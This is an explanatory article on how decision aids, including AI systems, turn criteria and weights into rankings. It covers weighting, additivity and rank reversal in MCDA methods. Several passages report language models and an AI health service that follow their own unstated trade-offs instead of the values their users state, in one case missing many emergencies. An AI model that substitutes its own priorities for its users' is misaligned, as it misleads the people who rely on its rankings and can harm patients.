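# Value aggregation failures in AI systems that rank options for human decisions

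## How a decision aid turns values into a ranking

A decision aid is a tool that helps people choose among options, such as which patient should receive an organ, which applicant to interview or which public project to fund. Many decision aids produce a ranked list by scoring every option on each *criterion*, a quality people use to judge the options, such as cost or safety, and then combining the scores into a single number. The field that studies these methods is multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA). An option is rarely the best on every criterion, so almost any ranking depends on a judgment about how much of one benefit is worth giving up for another. People used to make that judgment. AI systems now make part of it, and in some aids all of it, so the ranking may no longer represent the values of the people who will act on it.

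### From criteria to an ordered list

Suppose a regional board has to rank three flood-defence projects. It cares about the homes a project protects and the state of the local habitat afterwards. Engineers and ecologists score each project from 0 to 100 on both, and higher is better.

| Project | Homes protected | Habitat index | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 70 |
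| C | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The last column is a *weighted sum*. The aid multiplies each score by the *weight* of its criterion, then adds the results for each project. Here both weights are 0.5, so project A gets 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65. Project B ranks first, then A, then C.

Analysts who follow the UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) do most of their work before the arithmetic. They start from objectives and pick criteria that measure progress towards them. This choice is a value judgement, because an objective without a criterion doesn't count towards the score. The analysts then fill in a performance matrix, a table of how every option does on every criterion. For this step they rely on evidence and subject experts and exclude the people whose preferences the model will represent, which keeps what an option achieves separate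 from how much anybody wants it.

Raw measurements come in units that cannot sensibly be added, such as homes and hectares, so *normalisation* converts them to a common numerical scale. The conversion can be non-linear. In the guide's example of a crisis-response centre, raising capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, while raising it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. Analysts can fix the scale's end points in advance, as in the flood table, or give 0 to the worst option on the list and 100 to the best. With the second method, adding an option can change the other options' scores. This is one way to get *rank reversal*, a change in the order of two options caused by something that should not affect it.

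The aid then multiplies each score by a weight, whose meaning depends on the range of the scale it multiplies, and adds the results. Adding lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, which is how A stays close to B despite its middling habitat score. Adding also assumes that the rate at which the board would trade homes against habitat doesn't depend on how an option scores on any third criterion. According to the guide, a stakeholder who answers "it depends" when an analyst asks for a preference is a warning sign that this assumption may not hold.

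Finally, the aid sorts the totals and displays them. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so only the differences between totals are meaningful. B, at 70, is not 1.75 times as good as C, at 40. If the aid shows only the order, users can't see that B beats A by 5 points and A beats C by 25. Official practice adds a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies the inputs and checks whether the order changes. This is the last step in *Use of MCDA in options appraisal of economic cases*, a shorter guide for British policymakers.

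### Where AI enters

AI can take over different stretches of this pipeline. The most conservative arrangement keeps a fixed formula and lets a model predict some of its inputs. The United States allocates donated lungs this way. Under HRSA's *Guide to calculating lung composite allocation score*, which the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) updated in May 2026, each candidate gets a score out of 100 from eight attributes. Statistical models predict two of them: how many days of the next year the patient would live without a transplant, and how many days of the next five years with one. A rating formula then converts each prediction to a percentage. For urgency it is

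(25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24,

where d is the predicted number of days without a transplant. A drop in d from 300 to 200 lifts the rating from about 3% to about 14%, and a further drop to 100 lifts it to 39%. The curve magnifies differences among the sickest patients, and somebody chose it for that reason. The two survival ratings each carry a weight of 23.6111, candidacy as a child 18.8889, and the efficiency of getting the organ to the patient 15; blood type, antibodies, height and having once donated an organ get 4.7222 each. Candidates then line up from the highest total to the lowest, and the first on the list gets the first offer. The machine's part is to estimate facts. The trade-offs are public policy, printed to four decimal places.

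*HugSelect* (Joonbakhsh, Adalı and colleagues, 2026) describes a more automated tool, which helps software engineers choose among 71,274 AI models in a public repository. A language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) turns the engineer's request into criteria. Other software extracts each candidate's features from its description and its perceived quality from user discussions. The final score is still a weighted sum, and the engineer can see how much each criterion contributed to it.

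Other aids learn from past choices. Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025), in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, trained one on 5,000 questions about insurance plans. Each training case pairs a choice of plan with the level of risk tolerance it expresses. For a new question, the program finds stored cases similar to each available plan, estimates the risk tolerance that choosing that plan would express, and picks the plan whose estimate is closest to the tolerance of the person it serves. The trade-off between a low premium now and a large bill later is only implicit in the examples.

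A language model can also do the ranking itself. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models the records of households seeking housing help in St. Louis and of patients arriving at an emergency department. Each model compared two cases at a time and picked the one to put first, and an algorithm combined thousands of these choices into one ranking. This method has no list of factor weights for anyone to inspect.

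In other systems, the formula stays and a language model supplies its weights. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, prompted models to play the intake desk, the provider and the scheduler of an outpatient clinic. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, providers' idle time and overtime from 1 to 9, and the researchers turned the ratings into weights for choosing an appointment schedule. In *CritLens* (2026), a tool for choosing products with the help of reviews, the language model also drafts the criteria, working from a request such as "select all-in-one printers for a remote work team". It then compares them in pairs using the *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP), an MCDA method that derives weights from pairwise judgements on a 1 to 9 scale. A person reviews the draft. The resulting formula looks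 as transparent as the lung score, but the trade-offs in it may be ones that nobody ever held.

### What a faithful ranking has to do

There is no agreed definition of success. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that the definitions, when given at all, were diverse and often shallow. A narrower definition is enough for ranked lists. A ranking is *faithful* if it follows from the trade-offs its decision maker accepts on reflection, and changes only when those trade-offs or the relevant facts change. A tester can't look up a person's reflective trade-offs, but can check some consequences of this definition from outside.

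One test is whether the ranking respects dominance. An option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one; the other is then a *dominated option*. A and B both beat C on homes and on habitat, so C must never rank above either. A weighted sum with positive weights always meets this requirement, because every term in C's total is smaller. A language model that ranks three projects from their descriptions is not guaranteed to meet it. The test can mislead if the list of criteria is incomplete. In the Government Analysis Function's worked example, two of the six options are dominated, but the guide warns against eliminating them because cost is not among the criteria.

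The order of two options should also stay the same when others join or leave the list, a property called *option-set independence*. If the board drops C, B should still lead A, and on fixed scales it does, by the same 70 to 65. A new option can come with new information, such as a survey showing that the river floods less often than everyone thought. The order may then change because the relevant facts have. Aids that read the whole list at once may lack this property. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested a commercial decision model in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* and found that every kind of option they added shifted the odds between two others.

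The order in which the aid receives the options should not matter either. A spreadsheet meets this requirement, but language models that score several candidates in one prompt often do not, and the usual quality measures can miss the problem. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) compared five trained models that score text passages for relevance to a query. On a standard measure of ranking quality, the five were within 0.010 of each other. The researchers then shuffled the same passages and recorded which ones scored above a cut-off. The retained sets overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84 between shuffles, depending on the model, where 1 would mean identical sets. The quality measure uses only the order of the top ten, so it can miss score changes that move passages across the cut-off. If job applicants were scored this way, the order in which they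 were listed could determine whether someone near the cut-off got an interview.

All three requirements are about keeping the ranking unchanged. A rule that always listed projects by a fixed serial number would satisfy two of them, so a faithful ranking must also respond to changes in the decision maker's stated trade-offs. If the flood board gives homes a weight of 0.7 and habitat 0.3, A's score rises to 71, B's falls to 66, and the top two swap places. The switch happens at a weight of 0.6 on homes, where both score 68.

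The lung score went through such a change. In November 2025, the board of the US transplant network voted to raise placement efficiency from 10 points to 15 and shrink everything else in proportion, according to HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. This can reverse the order of two candidates who differ in only two ratings. If one is 20 percentage points ahead on waiting-list urgency and the other is 40 ahead on efficiency, the old weights give the first a 5-point advantage for urgency and the second a 4-point advantage for efficiency. Under the new weights, those advantages are 4.7 and 6 points, so the second candidate ranks higher. The order should change in this case because the stated policy changed, even though the patients did not.

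Changing the weights in a formula changes its scores predictably, but whether a language model's recommendations respond to stated values has to be tested. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They gave models written cases and asked, in separate queries, for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and for a recommendation. Suppose that missing an emergency is k times as bad as an unnecessary referral. If p is the probability of an emergency, sending the patient home has an expected loss of k × p and referring has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the model should refer whenever p exceeds 1/(1 + k). At k = 1 the threshold is 50%; at k = 5 it is about 17%. The researchers stated various values of k in the prompt and inferred from each model's decisions which k it had applied. GPT and DeepSeek models with step-by-step reasoning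 switched on followed the instruction closely over most of the range. Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. With reasoning off, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted.

Longer lists of values seem harder to handle than a single trade-off between two errors. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers put a model's own ranking of 16 values into its instructions. The model's choices rarely moved closer to that ranking and often moved further from it.

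### Why there is seldom an answer key

Only part of the ranking pipeline can be checked against observed outcomes. HRSA can compare predicted survival with the number of days patients survive, but no similar observation could show that 23.6111 is the right weight for survival. Boresta and colleagues say of weights that come from language models that "no external reference exists against which to check them", so they use only internal checks.

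The triage study shows how much a model's recommendations can depend on the part without a reference. Yamin and colleagues found that several leading models were all very good at telling emergencies from other cases, scoring 0.95 to 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their recommendations differed much more. An earlier study had found that the consumer service ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of emergencies while sending about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. Without any instruction about priorities, the other model families caught 94 to 100%, with false alarms between 12 and 28%. Yamin and colleagues attribute most of this gap to unstated priorities, but not all of it, because the service also missed more emergencies than its underlying model's probability estimates would predict. They write that "there is no universally correct utility function."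 A crowded city hospital and a remote clinic, for example, may reasonably want different trade-offs.

Much the same is true of the lung score. Patients and transplant physicians have asked HRSA to undo the new weights. Data can help assess their factual objections, such as the warning that more high-risk patients will die waiting, but can't determine how much added risk a more efficient system would justify.

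Researchers who do report accuracy have needed correct answers to compare against. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, had language models carry out the whole AHP sequence, from criteria and weights to the final choice, on legal questions that already had accepted answers. GPT-4o-mini improved from 73.3% to 78.3% when it followed the AHP steps, while two smaller models got worse. Accuracy makes sense there because the correct answer exists independently of the criteria used to reach it. A flood board's decision has no such answer. Mainali and colleagues tested their systems on the same questions for each of three invented decision-makers, with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1, because the correct plan depends on whose values count. A real person's risk tolerance isn't given in advance. Joonbakhsh and colleagues compared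 their tool's lists with the models that published studies had used, which they call a proxy. This measures agreement with past choices, and a research team may have picked a model because it was popular or already installed.

A ranking can still be tested for consistency, but that takes more than one measurement. Pokharel and colleagues counted circular verdicts, in which a model puts one household before a second, the second before a third, and the third before the first. They also ran the whole procedure twice and compared the two orders. The Llama model produced the fewest circular verdicts on all four sets of records. Qwen's rankings were the most repeatable, but it produced the most circular verdicts on three of the four sets. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure can detect a model that is biased in a perfectly consistent way. The flood formula can be biased in this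 way too. If habitat has a weight of 0.95, the formula will respect dominance and rank B first every time, whether or not C is included, even though the board may care mostly about homes.

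## What a criterion weight means

A weight of 0.95 on habitat looks lopsided, but the number alone doesn't reveal how many homes the board would give up for a healthier river. That also depends on the scales behind the scores. In general form, a weighted sum is

V(x) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the performance of option x on criterion i, vᵢ is the curve that converts this performance to a score, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, scale every curve to run from 0 at the worst level of its criterion to 1 at the best, with weights that add up to 1. A weight is then the amount the total gains when one criterion moves from its worst level to its best and nothing else changes.

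If the curve is a straight line, one unit of criterion i adds wᵢ/Rᵢ to the total, where wᵢ is the criterion's weight and Rᵢ is the distance from its worst value to its best. The *trade-off rate* between two criteria is how much of one is worth giving up for one unit of the other. Here one unit of criterion j is worth (wⱼ/Rⱼ) ÷ (wᵢ/Rᵢ) units of criterion i, so the rate depends on the ranges as well as the weights.

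Suppose the homes scores in the flood table are based on the number of homes protected, with 0 meaning no homes and 100 meaning 1,000. Project A then protects 800 homes, B 600 and C 400. The table below combines these fixed ranges with ranges set by the best and worst projects on the list, always with equal weights.

| Range for homes | Range for habitat | Homes that one habitat point is worth | Score of A | Score of B |
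|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 0 to 100 | 10 | 65 | 70 |
| 400 to 800 | 0 to 100 | 4 | 75 | 65 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 40 to 80 | 25 | 52.5 | 80 |
| 400 to 800 | 40 to 80 | 10 | 62.5 | 75 |

A protects 200 more homes than B, and B is 30 habitat points better. B should rank first only if a habitat point is worth more than 200/30, or about 6.7, homes. Narrowing the homes range without changing the weights cuts the rate to 4 homes per point and puts A on top, a kind of reversal that the next section examines. To keep the original rate of 10, the analyst has to lower the weight on homes from 0.5 to about 0.29, which puts B ahead again, 71 to 64. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* states the principle that a criterion with a wider range should get a larger weight, other things being equal.

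### Asking about swings

If asked whether homes matter more than habitat, a board member will probably say yes, but that answer doesn't determine a weight because it leaves out how much of each is at stake. Protecting one more home may matter less than reviving a dead river, while protecting a thousand homes may matter far more than slightly improving a habitat index. Parnell and Trainor (2009) observe that many analysts who don't know the mathematical theory set weights based on importance alone.

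The shorter British guide, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), illustrates the mistake with a family choosing a car. If all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety should get a small weight even though the family still cares about it, because the weight applies to the difference between the safest and least safe cars, and that difference hardly matters. The mistake is to give safety a large weight because it is important in general.

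In *swing weighting*, participants compare such differences directly. They look at the step from the worst to the best level on each criterion and pick the one they would most like to have. That step gets 100 points, and they rate the others against it, so a step half as valuable gets 50. On the flood list, the board would compare going from 400 to 800 homes with going from 40 to 80 on the habitat index. If it gave habitat 100 and homes 60, the weights would be 0.625 and 0.375, and one habitat point would be worth about 17 homes. The board can then check whether it would make that exchange. The guide treats swing weighting as essential. Under the Treasury's rules for appraising public spending, simple scoring and weighting without it is not acceptable, because of its "lack of transparency and objectivity". Swing questions have definite answers, though people still make errors with them, as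 a later section describes.

An analyst can also infer weights from decisions. In *Ethics2vec*, Bontempi (2025) asks what trade-offs a person accepts by going along with a machine's choices. His example is a self-driving car trained in the Arizona desert and now driving in central Naples. Suppose that in Arizona a pedestrian is present in 1 of every 100 situations where the car might brake. Suppose also that a slightly more cautious setting would make the car brake for an extra share of pedestrians and an equal extra share of empty roads. The current setting is then optimal only if missing a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as braking for nothing. If a pedestrian is present in 5 of every 100 such situations in Naples, the same setting is optimal there only if a miss is 19 times as bad.

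Bontempi concludes that an Italian driver who accepts the car's driving style implicitly puts a lower weight on human life than its designers intended. In a simulation with 20 artificial agents, he recovered the ratios between weights from the agents' decisions and error rates. The calculation gives the weights that would justify the driver's behaviour, but it can't establish that she holds them, and she may well reject them once they are stated explicitly.

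### When adding scores is justified

Even good weights are useless if a weighted sum can't represent the board's preferences. Those preferences must satisfy *mutual preferential independence*. This means that, for every group of criteria, the board's order of preference among combinations within the group stays the same whatever levels the other criteria are held at, as long as those levels are the same for all the combinations. Smith and Dyer cite the classical result that, with at least three criteria, an additive value function exists if and only if this condition holds. The theorem also needs some technical assumptions, including that each of the three criteria makes a difference to the board.

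With only two criteria, as in the flood table, independence is too weak to guarantee an additive score. It requires only that the board always prefer more homes for any given habitat, and better habitat for any given number of homes. An additive score also requires the Thomsen condition. Suppose the board is indifferent between 500 homes with a habitat index of 50 and 600 homes with an index of 40, and also between 600 homes with an index of 60 and 700 homes with an index of 50. Under the Thomsen condition, it must then be indifferent between 500 homes with an index of 60 and 700 homes with an index of 40. A board could prefer one of those last two options and still always want more homes and better habitat, but no additive score would represent its preferences. Having more criteria doesn't always remove the problem. Gonzales, of Université Paris 6, gives an example showing that independence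 doesn't guarantee the Thomsen condition when only two of the criteria are "solvable", which roughly means that they can be adjusted finely enough to offset changes in the others.

A safety floor breaks the three-criterion condition. Suppose the board adds a safety score for how likely each defence is to hold in a severe storm, and gives all three criteria equal weight. Project B scores 60 on safety. A new project, D, scores 100 on homes, 95 on habitat and 10 on safety, and wins by 68.3 to 66.7. But suppose the board considers any safety score below 50 unacceptable, however many homes sit behind a wall that will probably fail. The board then trades homes against habitat only when safety is at least 50, so its preferences over homes and habitat depend on safety, which independence rules out.

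Raising the weight on safety to 0.36, with the rest divided equally, would put B ahead of D. But that weight would also reward a move from 60 to 90, where the board may think both projects safe enough. An analyst could instead give the safety curve a jump at 50 that is bigger than anything the other criteria can add. This amounts to a pass-or-fail test, and it is clearer to apply the test openly. The Government Analysis Function allows analysts to set an absolute minimum on each criterion and remove options that miss it before any scoring, though it warns against restricting the range unnecessarily. A floor at 50 rejects a project at 49 however good it is otherwise, so the board must be willing to accept that result.

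*Outranking* methods, which compare options pair by pair, were built for cases where strength on one criterion shouldn't make up for weakness on another. However, they only rank the options, so the board couldn't compare the size of a benefit with its cost.

Even when preferences meet the condition, an analyst can write down the wrong sum. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years, and a term for consumption. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so a correct additive function exists. Suppose an analyst asks which quality of life lies halfway between 0.2 and 1. In an additive model, the midpoint is the level at which the person would give up as many years to get from 0.2 to the midpoint as to get from there to 1. For this person it is about 0.45, but the natural answer to the analyst's question is 0.6.

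The wrong curves can reverse a choice. With consumption equal, this person prefers 30 years at quality 0.5 to 5 years at quality 1, because quality times the square root of years is about 2.7 for the first and 2.2 for the second. Suppose the analyst draws each curve from answers about that criterion alone, over ranges of 0.2 to 1 for quality and 0 to 50 for years, and weights the two equally. The 5 years then score 0.66 and the 30 years 0.57. Smith and Dyer's article is written as an argument between the two of them, which began over a US Air Force study that compared 43 systems on 134 criteria. Dyer argued that drawing the curves separately adds an assumption about how strongly people prefer one level to another. Smith objected that people do this all the time without mentioning the assumption, and Dyer agreed.

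### Balanced options that never win

Three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two criteria. None dominates another. If the criteria have weights w and 1 − w, the options' weighted totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. At least one of w and 1 − w is 0.5 or more, so the balanced option never comes first. A balanced option would need to score at least 0.5 on each criterion to tie for first.

Someone using an aid that lets people explore a list by changing the weights could therefore try every setting and never see the compromise ranked first. A sensitivity analysis that varies only the weights would miss it too. Whether this result is an error depends on where the scores came from. If 0.45 correctly measures what the middling level is worth to the person, and their preferences are additive, they do prefer one of the extremes. If the analyst assumed that value rises in a straight line from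 the worst level to the best, the compromise may have lost because of that assumption. With square-root curves, which give early improvements more value than later ones, it scores 0.67 and wins at any weight from 0.33 to 0.67.

The United Nations made a change of this kind to its Human Development Index in 2010. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) reports that the index had been a weighted average, and that its developers replaced this with the cube root of health × education × income so that strength in one area would make up less fully for weakness in another. On the same principle, the two extreme options above would score 0 and the balanced one 0.45. Taking logarithms shows that this is still an additive model, but with different curves.

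A board that ranks a few projects by hand can test whether any set of weights fits its judgement. Northeastern University's *Finding Linear Explanations for a Given Ranking* describes RankExplain, software that checks whether any linear scoring function can reproduce a given ranking exactly. If none can, it looks for the one with the smallest total error in position. If the board ranked the compromise first, RankExplain would find no exact match. The board would then know to check the curves, or its own ranking, before adjusting the weights further.

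### Weight and actual influence

Readers of a ranking often take a weight as a measure of how much its criterion decides the order. In *Step 5*, a training presentation from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Kovacic lists relative importance and trade-off as two meanings of a weight. The two can differ greatly. In *ShaRP*, Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues (2025) score eight college applicants with weights of 0.4 on school grades, 0.4 on an admissions test and 0.2 on an essay. Ranking by the essay alone gives the same top four in the same order, because the top six all have grades and test scores that add up to 9 and differ only in their essay's contribution to the total.

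Paruolo and colleagues attribute the gap between a criterion's weight and its influence to differences in variance and to correlation between criteria. In their example, a dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If publication scores have seven times the variance of the others, and the three are uncorrelated, publications account for 78% of the variance in the total and each of the others for 11%. Standardising the scores removes this difference. But if teaching and administration then have a correlation of 0.7, each of them alone can explain 66% of the variance and publications only 23%, percentages that add up to more than 100 because teaching and administration explain some of the same variance.

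They applied a more general form of this measure to published indices. It gives the average fraction by which the variance of the total would fall if one criterion were fixed. Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) applied it to three more indices in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*. For the comparison below, the researchers rescaled the influences within each index so that they add up to 100%.

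| Index | Criterion | Weight | Share of influence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times Higher Education, 2008 | Teacher-student ratio | 20% | 9% | Paruolo and colleagues |
| Resource Governance Index | Reporting practices | 40% | 30% | Becker and colleagues |
| Resource Governance Index | Safeguards and quality controls | 20% | 28% | Becker and colleagues |
| Good Country Index | Culture | 14% | 24% | Becker and colleagues |
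| Good Country Index | International peace and security | 14% | 2% | Becker and colleagues |
| Water Retention Index | Slope | 20% | 31% | Becker and colleagues |
| Water Retention Index | Percolation to groundwater | 20% | 10% | Becker and colleagues |

In the 2009 Human Development Index, weights ranged from 11% to 33%, but holding any one of the four criteria constant would have cut the variance in countries' scores by 78% to 84%. Countries that did well on one criterion tended to do well on the others. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic".

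Both teams also looked for weights that would give each criterion the influence the developers had apparently intended. For the Water Retention Index, whose criteria are only weakly correlated, Becker and colleagues found suitable weights between 0.10 and 0.29. For the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly 58 countries manage their oil, gas and mining, they needed a weight of 1.30 on reporting practices and −0.46 on safeguards. With a negative weight, a country would lose points for better safeguards, and a dominated option could rank first. When they allowed only positive weights, almost all the weight went to reporting practices, and South Africa fell 31 places.

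Such results don't show that the original weights were wrong. A criterion's influence depends on which options are on the list, while a trade-off rate should depend on what the decision maker values. In the lung score, having once donated an organ carries the same weight as blood type, but it can change the order only when a past donor is waiting. This limited influence is no reason to change its weight. The fault is in the way many developers choose weights. Some ask experts to divide 100 tokens among the criteria according to importance, then put the answers into a formula that uses them as trade-off rates, even though nobody asked the experts how much of one criterion they would give up for more of another.

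A criterion's influence is still worth reporting alongside its weight, and it can differ between scores and ranks. Pliatsika and colleagues measure influence with *Shapley values*, which average the difference a criterion makes across all combinations of the other criteria. In a ranking of 189 American computer science departments by publications, interdisciplinary work contributed most to Texas A&M's score, but computer systems research contributed most to its rank. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) extends the approach from criteria to weights.

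### The case for a weighted sum

Anyone can calculate the trade-offs in a weighted sum from its weights. Under the current lung score, a lead of 10 percentage points in waiting-list urgency offsets a deficit of about 16 in placement efficiency. A patient can object to that figure, and the officials responsible have to defend it or change it. Paruolo and colleagues say most composite indices are linear because linear indices are transparent and simple. They mention one index of market regulation whose developers first used a statistical technique that set weights by how the data varied, regardless of what anyone valued, and then replaced it with a simpler and more transparent scheme.

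The order can also stay the same despite large disagreements about weights. On the original scales, the flood projects rank B, A, C at any weight on homes below 0.6. If much the same options score well on all the criteria, as in the 2009 Human Development Index, people with different priorities will get similar rankings. Even the drastic reweighting of the Resource Governance Index moved most countries only slightly.

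A ranking is more sensitive to its weights when the criteria conflict. The Good Country Index includes a peace component that tends to move in the opposite direction from the other six, and when Becker and colleagues reweighted the index, Sudan rose 86 places out of 125. Rankings with close totals are sensitive too. In the shorter British guide's worked example, one option leads another by 85 to 78.5. Raising one weight from 50% to 60% and lowering two others by 5 percentage points each puts the second option ahead by 83 to 82.5. An aid can alert users to this by reporting the weight at which the leader changes. If the flood board agrees that the weight for homes should be between 0.3 and 0.5, and the leader stays the same across that range, it doesn't need to settle on an exact number.

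## Rank reversal in scoring formulas

Even when the weights are fixed, the ranking can change if the scale for each criterion depends on which options are listed. Suppose the flood board keeps both weights at 0.5 and its analyst uses *min-max normalisation*, which gives the worst project on the list 0 and the best 1 on each criterion. A contractor then proposes a fourth project, D (not the D in the safety example), which would protect 400 homes and destroy the habitat. D is worse than A and B on both criteria and no better than C on either, so nobody on the board wants it.

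| Project | Homes protected | Habitat index | Score without D | Score with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 0.625 | 0.8125 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0.25 |
| D | 40 | 0 | | 0 |

Adding D to the list lowers the bottom of the habitat scale from 40 to 0 and doubles its range. A's index of 50 was near the bottom of the scale and is now more than halfway up, so its normalised habitat score rises from 0.25 to 0.625. B already had the best habitat, so its score stays at 1. A therefore overtakes B, although neither project has changed.

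The new ranges changed the trade-off rate even though the weights stayed the same. One habitat point was worth 10 homes on the old ranges and is worth 5 on the new ones, which is below the rate of about 6.7 that B needs to rank first. As before, adjusting the weights to keep the rate at 10 would return B to first place.

Any new project with a habitat index below 20 has the same effect as D, provided it protects between 400 and 800 homes. Someone who wants A to win could therefore submit a project that the board is certain to reject. Removing projects can also change the ranking. If only A and B are on the list, each gets 1 on the criterion where it is better and 0 on the other, so they tie at 0.5 however large the differences are. A decision aid that rebuilds its scales whenever a user edits the list will change rankings in these ways without warning.

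### A copy of the leader

The academic argument about rank reversal began with *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* (1983), in which Belton and Gear used a copy of a good option to test the AHP, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty had devised. Their example has three equally weighted criteria and three options, also labelled A, B and C but unrelated to the flood projects. The original AHP turns judgements into shares by dividing each option's value on a criterion by the sum of all the options' values.

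| Criterion | Judgements A : B : C | A's share | B's share | A's share after the copy | B's share after the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 : 9 : 1 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Second | 9 : 1 : 1 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Third | 8 : 9 : 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Average | | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

B leads A by 0.47 to 0.45. After Belton and Gear add an exact copy of B, A leads both Bs by 0.37 to 0.29. The copy raises the sum on the first criterion from 11 to 20, but on the second only from 11 to 12. A point on the first criterion, which was worth as much as a point on the second, is now worth only 60% as much. This hurts B because its large lead over A is on the first criterion. As in the flood example, the exchange rate between criteria depends on which other options are on the list.

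*The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aires and Ferreira, 2018) reviews 130 articles on rank reversal, 99 of them about the analytic hierarchy process (AHP). It reports Salo and Hämäläinen's finding that when AHP expresses scores as shares of a total, adding or removing other options can put any option first unless some mixture of the others dominates it.

### Distances and outranking

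TOPSIS, another popular MCDA method, ranks options by how close they are to an ideal. The analyst normalises and weights the scores, then builds an imaginary ideal option from the best value on each criterion and an imaginary worst option from the worst values. An option's closeness is S⁻/(S⁺ + S⁻), where S⁺ is its distance from the ideal and S⁻ is its distance from the worst.

Shyur and Shih (2024), in *Resolving Rank Reversal in TOPSIS*, used the method to rank four fighter aircraft by speed, range and payload, with equal weights and min-max scales. With straight-line distance, the fastest aircraft, which also had the longest range, scored 0.59 and the runner-up scored 0.50. They then added a fifth aircraft and increased its range step by step. When its range reached 2.6 times the old maximum, the original leader and runner-up swapped places. With city-block distance, which adds up the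 differences on each criterion, they swapped at 2.0 times. That version of closeness is the average of the normalised scores, so it is the same as the flood formula, but with the scale stretched at the top instead of the bottom. The added aircraft ranked first, so a reversal doesn't require adding a bad option or a copy of an existing one.

Outranking methods compare options in pairs, but a third option can still affect how two others rank, because the methods have to combine the pairs into a ranking. *Ranking Irregularities When Evaluating Alternatives by Using Some ELECTRE Methods* (Wang and Triantaphyllou, 2008) explains how this can happen in ELECTRE II, a well-known outranking method. Suppose X strongly outranks Z, Y weakly outranks Z, and X and Y are level when compared directly. X ranks first because of its stronger win over Z. If a worse option then replaces Z, Y may strongly outrank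 it too, in which case X and Y tie.

The same effect occurred with data from a real choice among five sites for a wastewater treatment plant in Ireland. Site 2 came first and site 5 second, but lowering site 3's score by one point on all seven criteria made sites 2 and 5 tie for first. ELECTRE II also has a measure of disagreement that divides by the largest difference on the list, so changing one option can alter the comparison between two others.

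For some methods, an analyst can calculate how large a lead rules out a reversal. Mareschal, De Smet and Nemery De Bellevaux (2008) worked out when reversals can occur in PROMETHEE II, another outranking method. PROMETHEE gives each option two averages between 0 and 1: how strongly it beats the others, and how strongly they beat it. According to a later result that Aires and Ferreira cite, removing one of n options can't reverse the order of two others if one of them leads by more than 1/(n − 1) on both averages. Each average is based on a sum of n − 1 comparisons, and removing one comparison from each sum changes the difference between two options' sums by at most 1. With 11 options, the lead must exceed 0.1.

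### Five types and three tests

Aires and Ferreira sort reversals into five types.

| What changes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Someone adds or removes an irrelevant option | The order of the other options changes |
| A worse option replaces one that wasn't winning | The winner changes |
| Someone adds or removes an irrelevant option | Preferences become circular |
| The analyst splits the problem into smaller ones | Their results conflict with the overall ranking |
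| The analyst removes a criterion on which all options score the same | The order changes |

Removing a criterion on which all options tie can reverse a ranking when the criteria form a hierarchy. Suppose the flood board gives half the weight to homes and half to the environment, and splits the environmental half equally between habitat and noise. All the projects are equally noisy. On the original 0 to 100 scales, homes and habitat together contribute 52.5 points to A and 50 to B. If the board deletes noise and gives habitat the whole environmental half, B leads by 70 to 65. The reversal disappears if the board also reduces the environment's weight to account for the deletion, so that homes get two thirds and habitat one third. A then leads by 70 to 66.7.

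Wang and Triantaphyllou proposed three tests that don't require knowing the right ranking. The first replaces a losing option with a worse one and checks that the winner stays first. The second runs the method on two options at a time and checks that the results aren't circular. The third and most demanding, recomposition, combines those pairwise results into a ranking and checks that it matches the original. The min-max flood formula fails the first test because A takes first place from B if D replaces C. Its pairwise results aren't circular, but they tie A and B, so it also fails recomposition.

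In *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025) turned the tests into open-source software and ran them on 27 combinations of data and method, taken from worked examples of 20 published methods.

| Test | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Winner stays first | 26 (96.3%) | 1 (3.7%) |
| Pairwise results are not circular | 23 (85.2%) | 4 (14.8%) |
| Pairwise results reproduce the full ranking | 14 (51.9%) | 13 (48.1%) |

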